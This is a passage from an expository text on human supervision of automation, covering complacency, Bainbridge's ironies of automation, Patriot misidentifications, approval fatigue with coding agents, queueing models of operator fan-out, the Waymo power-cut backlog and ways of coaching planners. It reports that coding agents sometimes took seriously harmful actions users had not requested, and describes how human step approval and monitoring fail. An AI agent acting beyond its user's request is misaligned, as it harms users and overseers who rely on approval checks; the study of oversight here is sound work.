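Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. An operator who divides attention perfectly will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. In the example above, the best interval between looks was 200 seconds. If an experimenter gave that operator only 20 seconds to notice each fault, the operator would miss nine out of ten. They argued that an experimenter who wants to prove complacency has to work out the optimal rate of looking and show that the operator looked less often.

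They seem to be right about what counts as proof. The 1993 experiment recorded whether people responded to failures but did not track where they looked. Still, the whole result is hard to explain as sensible sampling. The automation whose reliability changed caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, while the less reliable constant automation caught 56.25%. Volunteers with the less reliable constant automation had more reason to check, yet they detected fewer of its failures. Either they looked too rarely or the other group looked more than it needed to, but nobody can tell which because the experiment stated no penalty for neglecting the steering.

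The dispute affects what designers should do. If operators are complacent, better training or reminders might help. If they are already checking the automation about as often as they should, telling them to pay it more attention will only make them neglect something else, and the designer has to provide an alarm or reduce the operators' other work.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the job itself is largely at fault. Designers automate the easy parts of the work, and operators then lose their skill without practice. Operators find it hard to keep watching the automation, yet they must take over when conditions are worst. She concluded that automation can leave people with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

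Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for any of them. Robotaxi remote assistance fits this description fairly well, since the staff mainly get questions that the car's software cannot settle. OPS-USERS fits it less well, because its designers deliberately chose which decisions the operator would make and built displays for them. Leaving the operator with leftover tasks is therefore a common way of designing automation, but a careful designer can avoid it.

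Bainbridge distinguished two kinds of skill that fade: manual control and knowledge of how the process behaves. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. She reasoned that an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. People develop knowledge of the process by applying it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less they use it. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

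The evidence Bainbridge cited on manual skill compared beginners with experts and did not follow anyone over time. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. These findings support Bainbridge's premise more for thinking skills than for hand-flying, and thinking skills matter more to someone who supervises a planner and never steers.

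She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

It was too strong to call this kind of monitoring "impossible". Mackworth's observers got worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them, and the volunteers in the 1993 simulation monitored well in 30-minute sessions when they had nothing else to do. But malfunctions were far more frequent in that simulation than they are in a power plant, so it was a fairly easy test.

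Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody, however alert, can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies fully to automated planners.

The last premise concerns taking over. When an operator has to step in, the process has usually gone wrong and needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

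Cummings and Thornburg, in *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, give two examples from the power industry: the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which contributed to at least 11 deaths. In both, operators had to switch from monitoring to emergency action under severe time pressure, and their poor understanding of what the automation was doing made things worse. Because successful takeovers rarely become widely known, these cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is.

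Designers can sometimes avoid the need for an operator to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A robotaxi can often just stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Bainbridge thought that nobody should build a process in which a fault becomes dangerous within seconds if there is no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

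For other systems, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get this practice in their normal work. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

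Her argument holds up, apart from the exceptions above. However, it is about the operator's job and does not show that automation makes a system worse overall. An automated plant could have fewer accidents than a manual one even if its operators handle the remaining emergencies badly.

### Lessons from Patriot

In the two Gulf wars, the US Army's Patriot batteries successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that the crews only monitored. But they also made an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the second war, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory report. The report attributes these attacks to misclassified radar tracks. In March 2003, for example, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew fired, and both airmen died. Britain's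 Ministry of Defence later found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

The crews could overrule the software, but that was of little use without time and independent evidence about the object. Looking at the screen more often would not have given them either.

Hawley and colleagues report that operators of earlier systems dealt with threats one at a time, whereas Patriot's operators manage a stock of missiles against many threats while software does much of the moment-to-moment decision-making. They group the resulting problems under loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. They also admit that, in air defence and many similar settings, nobody had a good understanding of what a supervisor's job consists of, how to support it or how to train people for it. Crews could not return to manual control because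 modern threats approach too fast.

The case fits Bainbridge's account well, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hawley and colleagues applied research from other fields to air defence in an introduction for commanders and designers. They did not measure how Patriot crews divided their attention or how much skill the crews had lost. The fatal errors also began with the software, so nobody can say how many a better-practised crew would have stopped.

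### Approving each step

AI agents that write software have made monitoring an everyday task for many programmers. An agent edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, and some commands can delete data or publish secrets. The programmer can approve each action in advance, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or let the agent run and interrupt it if something goes wrong.

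In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 69.2% of survey respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Participants tended to supervise an agent less closely as they grew more confident in it. One complained that following an agent too closely made a user "more of a maintainer of AI".

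People are bad at step-by-step approval, even though it looks like the safer method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's coding agent with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate program that checks each command blocked 89% of the same commands, whatever the length of the session. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it had let through.

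The agent was waiting for the testers' answer, so they could not have been looking elsewhere. They looked at the request and approved it without taking it in, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue". It points out that a person has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions to approve a step properly, and that current interfaces are not designed to help people remember all this.

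Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the results probably exaggerate the difference somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so by Moray and Inagaki's standard it might have been reasonable for them to read quickly. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the program blocked in the same test, and a program that blocked everything would catch every danger. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout the session.

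Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

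Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of these rejections must reflect preferences rather than mistakes in the plans. Still, people can judge a plan against their own goals, whereas a single command may mean little without its context.

This may also explain why taking part at each step helped users in another study. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested PISTA, an agent that divides its work into actions the user can inspect and change. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they found errors that the researchers believed a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. They could change each decision as well as accept or refuse it, which gave them a reason to understand it. With so few participants, though, the study cannot show whether they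 would have stayed attentive over hundreds of steps.

### Letting the agent run

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer steps and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to give the agent technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

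Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Users who approve every step can correct the agent by refusing one, so they need to interrupt only once they stop approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Most importantly, the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

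Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured those misses directly. They gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In some tasks, the fault made an automatic check fail and a comment explained the problem. In others, the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions.

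The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was almost useless as a warning. Time was more informative. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed the fault, they also spent a larger share of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Software that measures supervision by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily misclassify this as neglect.

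Programming skill helped people fix silent faults. Beginners fixed about 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If people who delegate their programming to agents gradually lose the skill, as Bainbridge's argument suggests, they will also get worse at checking the agents. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed for an earlier part of the project already felt "rusty", but the study did not follow anyone long enough to measure a decline.

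Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop does fit the earlier interviews, in which people said that an obvious error had jolted them into checking and that a run of good work had made them stop.

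## Deciding what to attend to first

A programmer with one coding agent has to decide how closely to watch it. An operator with several agents or vehicles also has to decide which one to deal with next, and the others may have to wait.

### Two kinds of priority

Operators set two kinds of priorities. They rank the mission's tasks, as when an OPS-USERS operator gives a target a high priority, and the planner uses the ranking to decide what the vehicles do. They also decide how to divide their own attention among the vehicles. These priorities can differ, because the vehicle with the most important task may need no attention while one with a trivial task is about to run out of fuel.

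When two vehicles need help, the operator should sometimes start with the less important one. Suppose drone A needs 60 seconds of the operator's attention and drone B needs 10, and each second of delay loses 2 points for A and 1 point for B. If the operator starts with A, B waits 60 seconds and loses 60 points. If the operator starts with B, A waits 10 seconds and loses 20. B should go first, although A loses points twice as fast. In general, the operator should divide the points lost per second of delay by the time the job will take, and start with the vehicle that has the highest result. This rule works only if the losses build up steadily. If A will miss its delivery unless the operator acts now, A should probably go first.

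*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which operators had clear mission priorities but still had lapses of attention. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military aircraft, which had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. The experimenters ranked the operators' duties, from getting the aircraft home on time down to answering messages, and marked each target as high, medium or low priority. Operators still sometimes forgot to arm and fire, leaving an aircraft circling over its target, and a high priority did not help if the operator had not noticed that the aircraft was ready.

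The harm done by a delay also depended on how much time the aircraft had to spare. The original routes brought each aircraft to its target 30 seconds early, so it could absorb a short delay but could miss its deadline after a long one. To divide their attention well, the operators had to know which targets mattered most and which aircraft had used up their spare time.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

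Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. This includes the time to pick out the vehicle, recall what it was doing, decide what it should do next and enter the command. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise.

Suppose the neglect time is 90 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds. After dealing with one vehicle, the operator has 90 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time to deal with 90/15 = 6 others. Counting the original vehicle, the operator can supervise seven:

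fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Mitchell and colleagues give the same formula, which comes from earlier work on ground robots. It assumes that the vehicles are alike and work independently, and that the operator deals with them one at a time and never rests. It also assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Seven is therefore an upper limit. The formula doesn't cover an operator who can direct a whole group with one command, which helps to explain how one person could supervise about 100 robots in a field trial.

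Neglect time also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. A robot's performance may collapse suddenly when something breaks, or decline slowly, as when a badly calibrated instrument takes it further off course. If the robot is allowed to stray 20 metres instead of 10, its neglect time is longer and the fan-out is higher, although neither the robot nor the operator has changed. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the performance standard is known.

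Average times also don't show how much a vehicle's needs vary. A vehicle that always needs help after 90 seconds has the same average neglect time as one that needs it after 10 seconds half the time and after 170 seconds otherwise, but the second is much harder to plan around. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that the two averages are not enough to describe or predict much of what matters about a vehicle's behaviour. They replace the averages with probabilities for how a vehicle's condition changes with and without attention. They also model which vehicle the operator is likely to choose and how long the choice takes, and then simulate the whole mission.

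### Adding the waiting time

Vehicles often wait for help. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish waiting while the operator works on the vehicle's problem, waiting in a queue while the operator helps another vehicle, and waiting because the operator has not noticed the problem. The interaction time already includes the wait while the operator works on the problem, so they avoid counting it twice. If W is the rest of the waiting time per interaction, their formula becomes

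fan-out = NT/(IT + W) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the estimate in the example drops from seven vehicles to 90/30 + 1 = 4.

This formula counts waiting as time the operator spends. That is right if the operator spends those 15 seconds working out which vehicle needs help. But while a vehicle waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another vehicle, and the formula already counts that time as interaction. Four is therefore better understood as a cautious estimate that penalises long waits than as the most vehicles the operator could serve. W also changes with the number of vehicles. A single vehicle never has to queue, but queues grow as vehicles are added, so a waiting time measured with four vehicles may be far too low for seven.

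In the experiment, operators' failure to notice problems caused 63% of waiting time when the mission plan changed rarely and 72% when it changed often. Queueing caused only 5% and 11%. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the number of vehicles one person can supervise would have a clear upper limit, because lapses of awareness are difficult to eliminate.

The two causes are related, since an operator busy with one aircraft is less likely to notice that another needs help. Still, judging from the figures, faster interactions would have removed only part of the delay. If a vehicle can recognise its own problem and send a request, the operator no longer has to notice it, and the remaining delay is mostly time the request spends in a queue.

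### The operator as a server in a queue

In queueing theory, a server is whoever handles the requests, such as a shop's only cashier. Mitchell and colleagues describe the operator as a single server who may interrupt one job for a more urgent one. In the simpler, standard single-server model, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, each takes a random amount of time, and the operator answers them in the order they arrive.

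Let S be the average time the operator spends on a request, R the number of requests per minute, and T the average time from request to answer. During a time T, an average of RT new requests arrive, so this is also the average number in the system at any moment. A new request has to wait for all of those, at S each, and then takes S itself:

T = RT × S + S, so T = S/(1 − RS)

If a request takes 30 seconds on average, S is half a minute, and the delays are as follows:

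| Requests per minute | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |

Suppose an operator can answer two requests a minute. If requests go from 1 a minute to 1.8, the average delay becomes five times as long, because requests sometimes come in bunches and a busy operator has little free time to catch up. Above two a minute, requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them, and the queue grows without limit.

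The queue in a small fleet cannot grow without limit, because a vehicle that is already waiting makes no new requests. But vehicles can still face delays that the simple fan-out formula leaves out. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the earlier example's averages of 90 and 15 seconds, as the standard model assumes, each vehicle in a fleet of seven waits an average of about 24 seconds before each interaction. In a fleet of four, the average wait is about 8 seconds.

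The fleet of seven still gets more done, with an average of 4.9 vehicles working acceptably without help at any moment, compared with 3.2 in the fleet of four. Whether seven is too many therefore depends on what happens to a vehicle while it waits. Mitchell and colleagues note that a delay may not matter much for a robot clearing mines, but can be extremely hazardous for an aircraft that has to meet deadlines and avoid threats.

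### Telling operators where to look

Software that can work out which vehicle needs attention most could alert the operator, or even make the choice. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) tested both ideas in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The robots had eight minutes to fetch 22 objects from a building whose layout was unknown at the start. The operator gave them destinations, corrected their routes and helped them to pick up objects. For each pick-up, the operator had to find a particular city on a map, a task that stood in for examining camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

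In a previous study with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. The drop was avoidable, because an operator with eight robots could leave two outside. Only three people used fewer robots than they had. Most sent in more than they could manage, then spent the last minute trying to get robots out before they had collected anything.

Crandall and colleagues used data from that study to simulate what would have happened if the operators had divided their attention differently. Their software looked for the best order in which to attend to robots in different conditions, such as those without a destination or those ready to pick something up. It allowed 24 possible orders in each of the eight minutes, which gives about 110 billion combinations. The model predicted that the best scheme it found would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three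 points.

Twelve new volunteers then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose which robot to help. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but the volunteers could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed a button marked "Next" and the software chose for them, although they could switch off a recommendation they disliked.

Scores did not differ significantly between the three modes. The average was lowest in automatic mode, partly because interactions took 1.6 seconds longer than in manual mode. People who had not chosen a robot themselves sometimes needed extra time to understand its situation. The model had assumed that changing the order of the robots would not affect how long each interaction took. Once the researchers put in the longer times, its predictions for automatic mode fitted the results well.

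A computer upgrade had also made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15, and the researchers had to correct the model for this too. Their scheme for directing attention was brittle in much the same way as an automated planner, because it depended on details its designers had not expected to change.

Eight of the 12 volunteers liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, even though they found it less work. In guided mode, the volunteers chose a recommended robot about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in manual mode, where they saw no recommendations. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed.

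Crandall and colleagues concluded that models should guide operators' attention, not dictate it, because a model will sometimes be wrong and an operator who is free to ignore it can use their own judgement. The argument is sensible, but the experiment supports only part of it. It shows that a carefully built model can fail for small reasons and that people dislike being forced to follow one. But guided mode did not produce significantly better scores than manual mode either, so the experiment does not show that guidance improves performance. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

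Guidance can also direct attention to the wrong problem. One version of the display that Mitchell and colleagues tested predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to spread out the work. They expected it to help, but when the plan changed often, operators performed worse with it than with any other version. Operators tried to improve the whole schedule for all four aircraft when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. They also asked more often to postpone deadlines, which took time and attention. Only three people used each version, so the result is weak evidence against forecasts in general, but it does show that a prediction can create work, which designers should weigh against the work it saves.

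### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

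Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic lights began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots more quickly.

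Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area. Waymo said that dark traffic lights did not cause all of these stops, since the total could include some caused by congestion, other drivers and ordinary road conditions. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually continued by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

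Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled ones. But only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at any time during those 11 hours, so some must have stopped more than once.

Even the lower number of cars had serious consequences. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

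### Why the requests piled up

The standard queueing model assumes that requests arrive independently. This is roughly true of robotaxis on an ordinary day, because a blocked lane in Phoenix has nothing to do with an odd junction in San Francisco. When many agents share the requests from a large fleet, a busy moment in one place usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere, so the agents can be busy most of the time without causing long delays. A power cut removes this advantage because hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once.

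Suppose a group of agents can answer 140 requests a minute and normally gets 100. If a power cut raises this to 160 for an hour, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 1,200. A new request then waits almost nine minutes for an agent. If the rate then falls back to 100, the agents need another half hour to clear the backlog. These numbers are invented, and in practice some cars would stop needing help while they waited, but demand only 14% above capacity can still cause long delays that continue after the surge ends.

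Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. Answering requests in order of arrival would then waste time on cars that were still blocked. The simple fan-out formula treats each car as a separate case, so it gives no way to identify one that is blocking ten others.

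Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". This is fair in that the cars stopped and requested help as Waymo had designed them to. However, the design was part of the problem, because a rule that makes a car wait for confirmation may be sensible for one car at a dark junction but can overwhelm staff when hundreds of cars follow it at once.

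### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, agents return to a shared pool after each request and then take the next one, which may come from any car. There are about 43 cars per agent, but this ratio is not a true fan-out because no agent has 43 cars to watch.

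The two totals also include cars and people that do not belong in such a ratio. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. The 70 agents include a specialist team that responds to collisions and deals with the police, and each agent can answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Some requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, have nothing to do with driving.

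Delays depend on how many requests need an answer and how long each answer takes. If any agent could handle any request, in 30 seconds on average, 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute. They could keep up with 3,000 active cars only if each car needed an answer less than once every 21 minutes. Waymo, like the other six companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, has kept its rate of requests secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close its agents normally are to that limit. However, it told Markey that requests per mile had fallen over time.

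SFCTA reports that at a San Francisco hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. The city's supervisors would have learned less from that ratio than from the number of requests per hour and the longest delays, both on a normal day and during the power cut.

The February figures may not describe the staff on duty during the power cut two months earlier, and they are now out of date. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, up from six in February.

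### What Waymo changed

A company with an overloaded queue can reduce requests, add staff or change the order in which staff handle problems. Waymo announced measures of all three kinds. Its filing to the commission describes a system that marks a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in these requests now also triggers an internal alert so managers can respond sooner.

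KQED reports that at the March hearing Waymo said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but a manager could not say how many people it had hired for this. The company also said it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. California had already passed a law requiring companies, by 1 July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Supervisor Myrna Melgar called Waymo's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. That is what one would expect of a system whose staffing depends on requests being mostly independent.

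Extra staff would help, but if a company kept enough agents on duty for a citywide power cut, most would be idle on other days. With triage, agents would clear the most harmful blockages sooner, but the queue would be just as long. Reducing the number of questions probably helps most in this kind of emergency, because nearly all the cars were sending the same one.

A car that requests confirmation less often makes more decisions on its own, and if one is wrong, nobody can correct it before the car moves. The Austin school bus case shows that a human answer can also be wrong, so removing a check does not necessarily make a car less safe. Whether it does depends on how often the agents' answers had prevented mistakes at dark junctions, which Waymo should be able to work out from its records.

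Marking a region as blacked out on the map also changes what the remote staff do. It lets them give every car in the area information it can use at each junction, whereas answering one car's question helps only that car. Closing the park to all the drones for the day of the concert works in much the same way.

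## Ways to coach an automated planner

An operator coaches an automated planner by changing its goals, what it takes into account or what it rules out, while leaving it to work out the plan. For example, the operator can mark part of a city as blacked out or close a park to drones.

### What counts as coaching

Coaching changes the plans an automated planner produces while leaving the planning to it. Approving a plan is not coaching, because the planner would produce the same plan again in the same circumstances. Rejecting a plan changes nothing unless the planner can use the reason. An operator who orders one vehicle to turn left has taken over the planner's job for that vehicle. Retraining a model belongs to design, because it changes how the model behaves on every later mission and engineers usually do it between missions.

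Operators can use coaching as an indirect way to give commands. OPS-USERS, the MIT test system, gave them no way to send a particular vehicle anywhere, but an operator who added a search task right beside the boat could be fairly sure the boat would take it. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, quote a participant who complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

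Researchers use several other words for coaching. Cummings and colleagues write that the operator "guides" the planner, and Clare and colleagues call this collaboration. *Preference-Guided Planning* (2018) describes experts who give a planner "advice". Older work on scheduling often uses "mixed-initiative" for systems in which a person and a program both contribute to the solution. These terms also cover activities other than coaching, such as repairing a finished schedule by hand.

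The main methods, roughly from least to most influence, are:

| Method | What the operator does | What changes inside the planner |
|---|---|---|
| "What if" query | Asks for a plan under a changed assumption | Nothing, unless the operator accepts the result |
| Changing tasks | Adds, removes or re-ranks tasks | The list of things to schedule |
| Changing weights | States how much each goal matters | The formula that scores plans |
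| Calling a play | Picks a named procedure | Several settings at once |
| Constraints and strategies | Rules out some plans, or some ways of building them | The set of plans it may consider |
| Examples | Shows how an expert would do the work | The rules it uses to make choices |

The order is only rough, since one badly chosen constraint can change a plan more than a dozen new tasks.

### Asking "what if"

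In a "what if" query, the planner solves a temporary copy of the problem with one thing changed. The vehicles keep following the current plan while the operator looks at the result. Operators can make these queries with the working schedule in OPS-USERS.

These queries are most useful when no plan can do everything. Suppose three drones have to visit nine clinics by noon, and the best plan reaches only eight. The operator might ask about moving the deadline to 12:20 and find that the drones could then reach all nine. Another query might show that a fourth drone would make no difference by noon, so the operator need not look for one. Clare and colleagues describe this kind of tool as a way to relax a constraint and test how much the schedule depends on it.

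### Adding, removing and re-ranking tasks

An operator can change the plan by editing the list of tasks, without changing the formula that scores the plan. In the coastal patrol example, adding one search task changed what both aircraft did. Removing a task frees time for others, and re-ranking a task changes how much the planner will give up to fit it in.

Suppose a high-priority task is worth 3 points, a medium one 2 and a low one 1, and a boat has time for either one high-priority task or two low-priority ones. The planner will choose the high-priority task, because it is worth 3 points and the other two are worth 2 together. If the operator raises the two low-priority tasks to medium, they are worth 4 points together and the planner will choose them instead. If the operator then marks all three tasks as high, the planner will still choose the pair, which is now worth 6 points. When every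 task has top priority, the planner can only favor doing more tasks over fewer.

Some aims are hard to express as tasks. An operator who wants all the vehicles to save fuel, or to search more widely and track less, would have to add and remove tasks continually, so it's simpler to change the formula.

### Changing the weights

Suppose a surveillance planner scores each plan by the share of the area it covers and the share of known targets it tracks:

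score = (coverage weight × coverage) + (tracking weight × tracking)

Plan A covers 60% of the area and tracks half the targets. Plan B covers 30% and tracks all of them. With a weight of 1.0 on coverage and 0.05 on tracking, A scores 0.60 + 0.025 = 0.625 and B scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the planner chooses A. With the weights swapped, A scores 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53 and B scores 0.015 + 1.00 = 1.015, so it chooses B.

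Now add plan C, a compromise that covers 50% of the area and tracks 85% of the targets:

| Plan | Coverage first | Tracking first | Both weights 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.625** | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.35 | **1.015** | 1.30 |
| C | 0.5425 | 0.875 | **1.35** |

The planner chooses C only when both goals have a high weight. An operator who can favour only one goal at a time will never get C, however often they switch between them.

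Clare and colleagues added weights like these to OPS-USERS. The operator could give high priority to covering the area, performing search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. A selected goal had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one usually had 0.05, which was enough to decide between plans that were otherwise equal. Destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected; even 0.05 would have given the planner a small reward for scheduling an attack the operator had not requested.

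The designers allowed only these on and off settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The drawback was that an operator could not make one goal slightly more important than another.

The weights could also cancel other coaching. When area coverage had high priority, the vehicles ignored search tasks that the operator had created and stopped actively tracking known targets. This behavior follows from the formula, but an operator who had just added a search task might easily have mistaken it for a fault.

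### An experiment with adjustable goals

Clare and colleagues tested these controls on 30 students and researchers, in three groups of ten. One group used OPS-USERS with its original, fixed formula, the second could select one of the five goals at a time, and the third could tick any combination. Everyone performed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with new orders every five minutes. The changing orders were first to cover as much area as possible and attack nothing, then to search in the south, then to prioritize close tracking over fuel and attacks, and finally to destroy every hostile target.

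The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. They covered similar areas, found and tracked similar numbers of targets, and destroyed similar numbers of hostile ones. However, the single-goal group found more targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when there was only one goal to pursue.

Letting operators adjust several goals seemed to improve their situation awareness. Operators received messages identifying some unknown targets as friendly or hostile, and had to correct the targets' labels. Both groups with adjustable goals did this more accurately than the group with the fixed formula. The group with tick boxes also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-goal group. It did better than the fixed group too, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Clare and colleagues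 think these operators were more aware because they were more involved in managing the goals.

That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the formula and whether operators could adjust it. The fixed formula counted assigned tasks by priority and favored short travel times, while the adjustable one used the five new goals. A fourth group with the new formula and no way to adjust it would have shown how much the adjusting mattered.

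The extra controls did not measurably increase workload. In the mission with changing orders, the experimenters measured reaction times at four points, and operators with tick boxes answered faster than those with the fixed formula at two of them. In the mission with fixed orders, reaction times did not differ.

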